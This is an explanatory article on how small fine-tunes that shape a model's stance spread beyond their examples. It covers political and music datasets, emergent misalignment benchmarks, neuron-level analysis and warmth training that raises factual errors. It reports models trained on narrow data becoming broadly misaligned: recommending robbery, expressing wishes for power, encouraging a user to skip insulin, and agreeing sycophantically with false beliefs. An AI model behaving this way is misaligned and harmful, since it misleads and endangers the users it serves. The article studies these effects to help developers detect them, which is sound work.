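# How far a small stance-shaping fine-tune generalises beyond its examples

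## What a stance-shaping fine-tune is and how its reach is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on a very large body of text. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has trained further, on conversations and ratings of answers, to reply to users' requests.

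Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples. It can teach a format or a skill, or it can shape the model's stance, meaning the views it favours, its tone, and how readily it agrees, refuses or hedges in conversation. A few dozen to a few thousand examples can shape a stance. These examples cover a tiny part of what users ask, but training on them changes weights that the model uses in every conversation.

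### What the training does

The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example answers and the training raises the probability that the model gives to them. For a prompt *x* and a supplied answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the training works hardest on words the model would not have chosen. The sum runs over the answer only. The user's question supplies context and adds nothing to the loss.

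This formula covers only the prompts in the training set, so two sets of weights can fit the same two hundred answers equally well and still produce quite different replies to a question about prisons. Which set training arrives at depends on the model's existing associations and on the sequence of weight updates.

Other methods differ in which weights they change or in what they learn from. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better-rated answer more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more probable.

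### One example: two hundred economics answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 technical economics questions for *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a market-friendly, a left-leaning and a balanced position. One question is what determines the optimal tax base. The market-friendly answer recommends narrow, well-defined bases with low rates and warns that taxes on capital distort investment. The left-leaning answer recommends including capital income and wealth in the tax base, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against equity and administrative cost. All three are in dry academic prose. The researchers instructed Claude to avoid political parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

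The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 separately on each set. Each training example contained only a question and an answer, so the model never saw a description of the position it was learning. The stance is a preference for markets and a suspicion of intervention. The response policy is the rule the answers follow, roughly "answer economics questions from a market-friendly position", although "answer like a conservative professor" fits the same 200 answers just as well.

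A developer who trains on such a set therefore needs to find out whether the policy holds on new prompts of the intended kind, such as an economics question outside the 200 or a reworded question from the set. The developer also needs to check for spillover, meaning changes that the examples neither showed nor were meant to teach, on prompts where nothing should change, such as a request for advice about a school or a holiday. Testers can only sample these prompts, because an open-ended assistant accepts almost any topic, role or context. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, begins its list of problems with the difficulty of testing such a system exhaustively.

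### The basic measure

The usual instrument is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written guide. Graham and colleagues asked theirs to rate political lean from 0 (strongly right) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strongly left), and to look for implicit signals such as what an answer emphasises or takes for granted. They divided the result by 100. Both the original and the fine-tuned model answer each test prompt several times, and the shift on prompt *p* is the difference between the two mean scores:

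$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}_{\text{after}}(p) - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}(p)$$

The shift for a topic is the average of Δ(*p*) over its prompts, and a negative value means a move to the right.

As an invented example, suppose the original model answers a question about burglary sentences five times and scores 62, 58, 60, 64 and 56, a mean of 60, or 0.60 after dividing by 100. After market-friendly training it scores 46, 40, 44, 48 and 42, a mean of 0.44, so the shift on this prompt is −0.16. If two other criminal-justice prompts shift by −0.20 and −0.09, the topic shift is the mean of the three, −0.15. The table gives more invented numbers for other topics and for the comparisons that the next part explains.

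| Invented shifts in mean score | Market-friendly fine-tune | Opposite twin | Balanced fine-tune | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.24 | +0.24 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Criminal justice | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Board games | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Breadth is the range of untrained topics on which the fine-tuned model differs measurably from the original. Graham and colleagues counted a shift as measurable if the 95% interval from resampling a topic's prompts 10,000 times excluded zero. Three prompts, as in the invented case, would seldom be enough to establish a shift. The measure can miss shifts that go in opposite directions on different prompts, because they can cancel within a topic. The researchers also picked the topics by hand, so they could not detect a shift on a dimension they had not thought of.

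### Controls that give a shift its meaning

A shift of −0.15 on criminal justice does not by itself show that the market-friendly slant was the cause, because training on any two hundred paragraphs of academic prose might have moved the score. The most direct check is to train a second model, a twin, in the same way on the same questions but with answers of the opposite stance. Topic, format and amount of training are the same for both, so when the twins' scores differ, as they do in the table, the content of the answers must be the cause.

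Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied the same logic to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that can appear after training on narrowly harmful examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues first produced it with insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment*. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained a benign control on the same prompts with good answers. On a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 the worst possible result, the harmful sets averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023. A control trained on secure code reached 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control set that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. When a control is loosely matched, a difference in scores may have causes other than the harmful answers.

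A neutral dataset in the same style can be used to estimate the effect of the topic and prose without the slant, which need not be zero. Graham and colleagues found that their balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, by about 0.05 on average. On Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model from Google, the balanced set produced a larger rightward shift than the market-friendly set (−0.060 against −0.039), so this measure gives no evidence that the slant pushed Gemma right. The balanced set probably had the larger effect because Gemma's original answers averaged 0.58, a little left of the midpoint, and even-handed text pulled them towards 0.5. A forced-choice test on the same model gave the expected order.

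Few-shot prompting puts example answers in the prompt without changing the weights, so it shows how much of a shift the examples can produce without training. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five training examples, told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on all topics, and repeated this with five different draws of examples. They use "amplification" to mean the gap between this baseline and the fine-tuned model. In the invented table, prompting reproduces most of the economics shift but almost none of the criminal-justice shift, so amplification is large only for criminal justice. Without the instruction to continue on all topics, the baseline is weaker and amplification looks larger than it should.

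Answers to questions unrelated to the stance should barely change, but which questions count as unrelated depends on the stance being measured. For politics, Graham and colleagues used 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, and the market-friendly and left-leaning models shifted on them by −0.02 and +0.05. In a parallel experiment with food-safety answers, where the judge scored how credulous an answer was, the shifts on the same prompts were −0.27, +0.27 and +0.59, depending on the training set. The prompts did not work as a control there because even advice about a board game, which has little political content, involves some way of handling evidence.

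Finally, a score can change because the output is damaged. The judge can identify the most obvious cases by scoring coherence separately from stance or harm. Domingues and colleagues count only answers that score above 50 out of 100 for coherence. They also test knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following before and after training, and flag any model that loses more than five percentage points while its misalignment rises. Graham and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics problems. All scored within one point of the original's 94.6%, except one trained on false food-safety claims, which fell to 78.4%. This drop makes that model's large shifts towards credulity harder to interpret.

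Discarding incoherent answers may leave a skewed sample. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. Domingues and colleagues therefore recalculated their shifts using only items that had valid scores both before and after training, and the results hardly changed.

A judge can wrongly mark a fluent answer as misaligned. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that a standard judge had marked as misaligned. Some were database queries or structured data given in reply to a person's question, and others answered serious questions in the style of a short story. One wrong answer about electrical sockets seemed to reflect lost knowledge rather than hostility. When they described the training data to the judge and asked it to disregard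 such carry-over from that data, the measured rates of misalignment fell. This carry-over is still spillover that a developer would want to know about, but it is not evidence of a new attitude.

### Why a single rate misleads

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have mostly reduced all this to one number, the share of a model's coherent answers that score below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The answers come from eight open-ended questions or a longer list of about fifty. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same set of answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned one model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on crude but harmless material, and measured rates of 5.88% and 4.52% respectively. A published figure of 6% might therefore reflect little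 more than training on something odd.

The wording of the questions also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker reported more misaligned answers when the questions kept superficial features of the training data than when they were worded plainly. The post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objects that the usual rate does not directly measure generality, which is what makes the phenomenon surprising.

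Domingues and colleagues built their benchmark, EMERGE, to take the single number apart. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on thirteen datasets, which gives 104 combinations. They then measured eight behaviours separately:

- abusive content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- dangerous content
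- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination, or invented facts
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear

Each behaviour has roughly 400 test items and its own scoring guide. The researchers remove items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice earns no score for giving more of it. They express the change in each behaviour as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse:

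$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *r* is the share of scored answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 0.20 to 0.40 gives a shift of 0.25. The division makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it magnifies changes where the starting rate is high. Deception in Gemma-4-31B began at about 0.70, so an average rise of 0.123 became a shift of 0.425.

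The old eight-question rate measured the overall size of the shift fairly well but was poor at showing which behaviours had changed. Across the 104 fine-tunes, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift over all eight behaviours, and one common dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation among the fine-tunes. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, though the rate was zero in both cases.

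Deception accounted for 63% of the largest disagreements between fine-tunes with equal rates, and it is one of the behaviours the judges measured least reliably. The two judges' agreement with a human annotator on deception was only 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Only one annotator was used, with about 22 answers per behaviour, and each combination of model and dataset had a single training run. The finding that profiles differ seems secure because it also holds for discrimination, where agreement was better, but how much they differ on deception is less certain.

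Using a fixed procedure removes part of the problem Gupta and colleagues found. Domingues and colleagues ranked eight models under fifteen pairs of thresholds, and at most, two neighbouring models swapped places. Comparisons within one study can therefore be sound even when its rates do not match another study's.

Stance scores also depend partly on the judge. Graham and colleagues re-scored their economics results with three other judges, and the pattern across topics correlated with the original scores at 0.98 or higher. But with GPT-4o as judge, the left-leaning model was further from the original model than the market-friendly one was (+0.24 against −0.14), while with Claude Sonnet 5 the market-friendly model was further away (+0.15 against −0.21). A forced-choice test needs no judge, but its results can depend on the order of the options. When the right-leaning option always came first,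 the market-friendly model shifted by −0.38, and averaging over both orders reduced the shift to −0.27.

Even a single named behaviour can be too broad to measure as one category. EMERGE pools three tests of sycophancy, and Domingues and colleagues found that their results changed by very different amounts. Tailoring political answers to the user's stated affiliation rose by 0.248, and agreeing with a user's wrong assertion rose by 0.125. Backing down from a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?" changed by only 0.005.

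## How a stance trained on one topic spreads to others

Chen, He and colleagues showed in *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) that fine-tuning a model on a political stance on one topic also changes its answers on others. They expanded a set of survey questions to about 6,000, covering crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, and paired each question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. When they fine-tuned a model on right-leaning answers about race, for example, its answers about the economy also shifted.

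That dataset is obviously political, so a developer who trained on it would know to check for political effects. Graham and colleagues tested whether the same spread occurs with data that most reviewers would consider harmless, such as their 200 economics answers. All their datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning.

### Economics answers that change views on crime

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset of 50 to 200 examples, making four passes through the data. They questioned the fine-tuned models on ten topics with some political content, eight everyday topics such as food and daily routines, and the hobby prompts that served as a control. The table shows selected results for economics. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

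| Topic | Market-friendly answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Work and education habits | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Leisure and aesthetics | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

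The market-friendly and left-leaning models moved in opposite directions on all eighteen topics, and only one of the 36 confidence intervals included zero. Graham and colleagues report that, outside economics, the market-friendly model shifted by an average of −0.186 and the left-leaning model by +0.168. On the ten political topics alone, the average shift was about 0.20 in each direction. The balanced model also moved by about −0.10 on crime and the environment, so the slant was not the only cause of the rightward movement on those topics.

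Questionnaires with fixed answer options, which need no judge, show a similar pattern. OpinionsQA takes 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of the American public and compares a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047. This gap shrank to 0.008 after market-friendly training and grew to 0.072 after left-leaning training. For the balanced model it was 0.034. The models also answered a German voting-advice questionnaire, in German. Like the original, the market-friendly model agreed most with the Greens, but its agreement with the pro-business FDP rose from 49% to 63%.

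The Political Compass Test results fit less well. The test places a respondent on an economic axis where negative scores are to the left, and the original model scored −8.38. Left-leaning training moved it to −10.00 and market-friendly training to −4.00, but balanced training moved it to −3.50. Market-friendly training therefore moved the model no further right than balanced training did, probably because the original model started so far to the left. A more basic difficulty is that political questions often have no single correct answer against which to define a bias, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*.

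A conversational tone in the training data can make a stance less visible in ordinary chat without making the underlying change smaller. Claude rewrote the economics answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant while keeping every argument. Models trained on these versions shifted less on the ten political topics in open-ended replies (−0.13 and +0.16). But when the models had to choose between two options, the market-friendly model trained on the conversational answers moved further right than the one trained on the academic answers (−0.37 against −0.27). It also crossed to the right-hand side of the Political Compass, at +1.38.

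### Workplace, music and food-safety data

Some of the datasets imitate material that a company might use. One has 62 practical finance questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank to pay for an acquisition. Fine-tuning on market-friendly answers produced a mean shift of −0.135, and fine-tuning on left-leaning answers produced one of +0.131. These shifts are roughly three-quarters the size of those from the academic economics sets.

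Another set has 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant, and it moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.152, about 90% of the shift from the left-leaning economics set. That is a large effect for so few examples, but their stance is fairly open. Asked about requiring staff to return to the office five days a week, the consultant warns that such rules fall hardest on carers and disabled employees and drive out women and under-represented groups. A reader would recognise this argument as progressive, so the finance set is better evidence that a slant can go unnoticed.

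The music data contain no policy arguments. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short questions about musical taste and answered them once with a preference for country music and once with a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop. The country-music model moved right by 0.30 on crime and 0.31 on the environment, and the other model moved left by 0.20 and 0.13. These shifts are about as large as those from economics. Six language models from six companies labelled the answers and test options as left or right without seeing the researchers' labels, and they matched those labels in 92% of cases. This suggests that the link between country music and conservatism is common in the text models learn from, but it does not show how many people would make the same link.

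Two further datasets, both about music, gave mixed results. The answers in one defend classical music and the idea that good taste must be cultivated, while those in the other celebrate popular music and reject such rankings of taste. The model trained on the classical music answers moved right on personal relationships (−0.19), left on the environment (+0.08) and hardly at all on crime (−0.04). Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor does not fit neatly at one end of the political spectrum, which implies that the model learns a type of speaker more than a position on that spectrum.

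Claude wrote all of these answers, so the effect might depend on something peculiar to machine-written text. To check this, the researchers also trained on questions and answers copied from the websites of American think tanks. Training on 147 pairs from conservative and libertarian organisations moved the model by −0.07, and training on 92 from progressive ones moved it by +0.11. These texts are openly political, and some of the progressive ones deal with criminal justice, so the results are weak evidence that a stance spreads to other topics, but they do show that human writing has the same kind of effect.

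One test used a non-political topic, food safety. Researchers trained three copies of GPT-4.1, each on a different version of the same 100 answers. One version was accurate and scientific in tone, one was accurate but written like a wellness magazine, and one was false. They then gave each model 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as giving up chemotherapy, and a judge scored how firmly the model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the scientific model 0.82, the wellness-tone model 0.58, and the model trained on false answers 0.10. That last model encouraged a user who was skipping insulin because they believed blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes.

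The wellness-tone result is the most informative of these. The model had seen no false claims and had kept its mathematical ability, yet it more often sympathised with users when it should have corrected them. A way of treating evidence had spread from the examples. Fifty supplement-sales answers, none claiming more than published research supports, had much the same effect, with a score of 0.59. There is no obvious explanation for the market-friendly finance model's score of only 0.51, since nothing in its training concerned health and the academic market-friendly model had improved to 0.82. Each dataset had only one training run, so differences like this between individual models may be partly chance.

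Gemma-3 12B shifted less than GPT-4.1. Its mean shift was −0.039 after market-friendly economics, about a fifth of GPT-4.1's, and +0.087 after left-leaning economics, about half of GPT-4.1's. The human-resources set shifted it by +0.046. The training setup may partly explain the smaller shifts. The researchers trained Gemma with LoRA, and the shift from left-leaning economics grew from 0.060 to 0.087 when they used larger added matrices or more passes through the data. Given the result of Gemma's balanced control, only the leftward spread clearly carried over in open-ended replies.

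### Whether a few examples in the prompt predict the spread

Fine-tuning takes time and money, so it helps a developer to know beforehand how a dataset will shift a model's stances. Graham and colleagues propose using their five-example prompts as a cheap preview, and the table compares these with fine-tuning. Its figure for other topics is the average of the shifts they list individually. In the last row, a positive number means more credulous, not more left-wing.

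| Training data | Trained topic, fine-tuned | Trained topic, prompted | Other topics, fine-tuned | Other topics, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-friendly economics | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Classical-music taste | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Food safety in a wellness tone | +0.48 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.15 |

On new economics questions, prompting recovered 70 to 80% of the shift. On other topics, it recovered about three-quarters of the left-leaning model's shift and almost none of the market-friendly model's. The researchers conclude that prompting shows which way a stance will spread but not how far.

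The reported results support that conclusion for the left-leaning and wellness data but not for the rest. On criminal justice, market-friendly examples in the prompt moved the original model 0.07 to the left, while training on such examples moved it 0.32 to the right. Prompting and training also moved the model in opposite directions with the classical-music examples, although the shift from training was close to zero. The two economics sets probably differ because GPT-4.1 already leans left on most of these topics. Five left-leaning examples only have to strengthen that lean, while five market-friendly ones have to overcome it on subjects they don't mention. If examples in a prompt shift a model's stance, developers have good reason to expect a larger shift after training, but they can't assume that training will have no effect just because prompting had none.

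The researchers tried the same comparison on two datasets from other groups. One contains answers in which GPT-4.1 states that it is conscious. Across twenty related attitudes, such as wanting more autonomy or resenting humans, the fine-tuned model expressed the attitude 31.5% of the time on average and the prompted model 27.4%. Single items differed much more. The prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87% of trials, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model, and sadness at the end of a conversation in 2%, compared with 24%. The other dataset was the insecure code that produces emergent misalignment. Putting examples of it in the prompt did not predict the misalignment, as the prompted model scored 94 out of 100 for alignment and the fine-tuned model 88.

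Describing a viewpoint in words is an even weaker substitute. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasises market efficiency, it adopted an academic tone but did not consistently adopt that economist's views. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos found something similar in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, where they trained three smaller models towards five positions from progressive left to conservative right. Fine-tuning changed the models' positions substantially, while explicit instructions to hold a given ideology added little. Their training material was large and deliberately political, so the result helps compare training with prompting but does not address unintended spread.

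### Sports teams and a shift without a direction

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, looked for the same kind of spread using training data that was even less political. Every example pairs the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with the name of a team. One dataset has 98 teams from coastal American states and the other has 99 from the South. Terry trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on each dataset, and predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

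To test this, Terry asked nine questions, fixed in advance, on topics including abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The models had to reply with a single digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely replies. The original model put more than 95% of the probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread the probability much more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. The original model rated support for gay marriage 9 almost every time, but both fine-tuned models occasionally rated it 1. The rating for support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was consistently 5 before fine-tuning and often 0 afterwards.

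The prediction failed. The coastal and southern models answered most questions alike, and neither had a consistent political lean. Both moved towards gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion rights, a liberal one. Most of the change was the same for both training sets, so it must have come from something they have in common, not from the teams' regional associations.

Terry offers two explanations of this kind. One is that the models simply learned to state opinions. The original Qwen tends to reply that it has no personal views, and training on about a hundred plain statements of preference could have weakened that habit. This would explain why answers on ICE moved away from 5, if 5 was a way to avoid taking sides, but not the results on gay marriage, where the original already gave a definite answer and the fine-tuned models sometimes gave nearly the opposite one.

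The other explanation is that training made the models less coherent, and the follow-up answers support it. Terry asked the models to explain each of the most unusual ratings fifty times. Some explanations defended the number, but others contradicted it. For example, after rating gay marriage 1, the southern model called marriage equality a basic human right or said that the number should have been a 9. Other explanations were nonsense about taco ingredients. The fine-tuned models had similar trouble explaining ratings that matched the original's, whereas the original model nearly always gave a sensible reason. If training had given the models new convictions, they should have been able to defend them at least as well as their old ones.

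The dataset's design may have added to the disturbance in a way Terry does not discuss. All the examples share one question, so the model is trained on 98 or 99 different answers to the same prompt. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of about 1%. Training therefore rewards the model for spreading probability over many answers to a short question about its preferences, and Terry's test consists of such questions. A control set with the same structure but a neutral subject, such as favourite colours, would show how much of the effect comes from the format.

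Both this set and the country-music data contain only matters of taste, but the music examples have a hundred different questions, and many of the answers give reasons, such as that country songs tell real stories. Those reasons express values that could apply to other subjects, while a team's name does not. The studies also used different models and tests, so the comparison can't establish that the reasons made the difference, but a stance is unlikely to spread from examples that don't express one.

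### Distance from the trained topic

If a model has taken on an outlook, that outlook should affect its answers to closely related questions more than its answers to remote ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference) tested this with training conversations in which the assistant voices liberal or conservative views. The researchers then asked the model direct political questions and broader questions about its worldview, and gave it a task that measures gender bias. The shifts were smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but they still appeared in the gender-bias task, which doesn't ask for the model's opinion.

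The same researchers also tried synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a belief through generated articles instead of conversations. Their articles were about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. This training changed the sentiment of answers on those subjects, but not answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on practical tasks. The two experiments differ in subject as well as format, so format may not be the only reason the effect was narrower.

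Graham and colleagues' figures show a similar decline. The economics models shifted by about 0.25 on new economics questions, 0.20 on the ten political topics, 0.13 on the everyday ones and 0.05 or less on hobbies. But closeness to economics does not fully explain the order. Market-friendly training moved answers about crime more than answers about economics. In the OpinionsQA survey, the gap between the market-friendly and left-leaning models was 0.24 on questions about guns, 0.14 on economic inequality and close to zero on automation, which is surely nearer to economics than guns are. The spread seems to follow the divisions in American opinion, so a developer who tested only the neighbouring subjects would miss some of the largest changes.

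### Neurons that several political topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for a reason why political topics move together. They used the dataset of Chen and colleagues and four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each of the six topics they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy, had both process the same text, and recorded the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a token. Each neuron *i* then received a score for how differently it behaved in the two copies:

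$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

Here *a* is the activation at token *j* and *N* is the number of tokens in the answers. The researchers kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for each topic. They called the neurons kept for all six topics general political neurons, and the other kept neurons topic-specific.

About 4.35% of the neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons that changed most with training on one topic also changed most with training on every other. In the version published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues place these neurons in the middle and later layers of the models.

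A neuron with a high score behaves differently in the two copies, but it may not affect the answer. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation patching, recording the chosen neurons' activations in a right-leaning model and inserting them into the original model as it generated text, while leaving all other neurons alone. Patching the general neurons shifted the original model's answers to the right on all topics. Patching the neurons for one topic shifted its answers clearly on that topic and slightly on the others, perhaps because the topics overlap. Freezing the general neurons during training also reduced the spread to other topics, while freezing randomly chosen neurons generally did not.

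These results help explain why training on a narrow political dataset rarely has a narrow effect, because the training mostly changes parts of the model that the topics share. The effect would probably be weaker in ordinary use than in these tests. Zhang and colleagues' test prompts told the models to write from a politically leaning perspective, and the judge could label an answer only as left or right, so even a model with no settled view would have received a political score. All the training data were also openly political, and it is not yet known whether data about country music or corporate finance would affect the same neurons. In a summary of their work for an ICML workshop, Graham and colleagues say that they do not yet know the mechanism behind their results.

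### Telling a change of outlook from a disturbance

The clearest sign that a model has acquired an outlook is that opposite training answers shift it in opposite directions across many topics. The economics models meet this test on GPT-4.1 and the sports models fail it. The test is not quite sufficient, because a strengthened link between words can also produce opposite shifts. Graham and colleagues also asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original model chose the option associated with "right" 47% of the time, the market-friendly model 54% and the left-leaning model 42%. Views on markets have no bearing on these questions, so the training had evidently also strengthened a link between words, though this link did not extend to east and west.

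A model that has acquired an outlook should also be unwilling to endorse the other side. To test this, the researchers wrote 85 prompts that invite extreme right-wing answers, for example about race and intelligence, and 85 that invite extreme left-wing answers, such as defences of revolutionary violence. A judge scored each reply for extremity from 0 to 1.

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
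|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Market-friendly economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Country-music taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The market-friendly model became more extreme on both sets of prompts, slightly more so on the left-wing set. The balanced model matched it on the right-wing set. Much of the extremity in the economics models therefore looks like a general loosening of the original model's caution rather than conservatism. The country-music model, however, scored more than twice as high on right-wing prompts as on left-wing ones. In the workshop summary, Graham and colleagues describe one model that gave extreme answers 28% of the time even to a very benign prompt.

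Market-friendly training also made the model's answers on the forced-choice test less consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options, the original model changed its usual choice on 18% of the questions. This rose to 40% after market-friendly training and fell to 4% after left-leaning training. Although the market-friendly model's average answer moved to the right, it does not hold a firm view on the questions where its choice depends on which option comes first.

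A single fine-tune can thus both change a model's outlook and disturb its answers, and the average shift does not separate the two effects. The left-leaning economics model shows the strongest evidence of a coherent outlook. Its shifts have the same sign on every topic and fade on hobbies, and its choices are steadier than the original model's. The market-friendly model shows the pattern across topics expected of a coherent outlook, but part of its shift also appears after balanced training, and its choices have become less stable. Terry's models show little sign of an outlook. Their changes were large, but they were the same for both sets of teams, had no consistent political direction, and often came with explanations that contradicted the answers.

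## How a trained manner or bad advice changes unrelated behaviour

The political and musical datasets taught models opinions and tastes, which mostly spread to other opinions. A dataset can also teach a manner of speaking without changing any opinion or fact in the answers, or teach harmful behaviour on one narrow subject. Both kinds of training can change behaviour that the examples don't show. In one large experiment, models trained to sound warm made more factual errors. In another, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance also recommended robbing a bank.

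The experiments on manner concern conversational stance directly. Most of the experiments on harmful content are analogies, because their examples teach insecure code or false information rather than an attitude. They still help show how far a narrow fine-tune can generalise and which features of the examples matter.

### Warm answers and factual errors

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used data from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled equally from six types of request, including factual, creative and technical ones, so that the models would not learn to be warm about only one kind of task. This gave 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation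 of the user's feelings. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and they compared 50 rewrites with the originals.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare the probability of an answer after an opening such as "My friend said" with its probability after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

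The tests had 500 questions each on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate on average by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably comes from particular models and from questions to which the researchers added something personal.

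These additions were short statements in which the user expresses a feeling, describes a relationship with the model, mentions the stakes or suggests a wrong answer. In one illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
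| None | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the gap. The last two rows come from a separate statistical analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. This general loss of accuracy accounts for about 7 of the 11 points for wrong beliefs, so only about 4 reflect the warm models' greater tendency to agree with the user.

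Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

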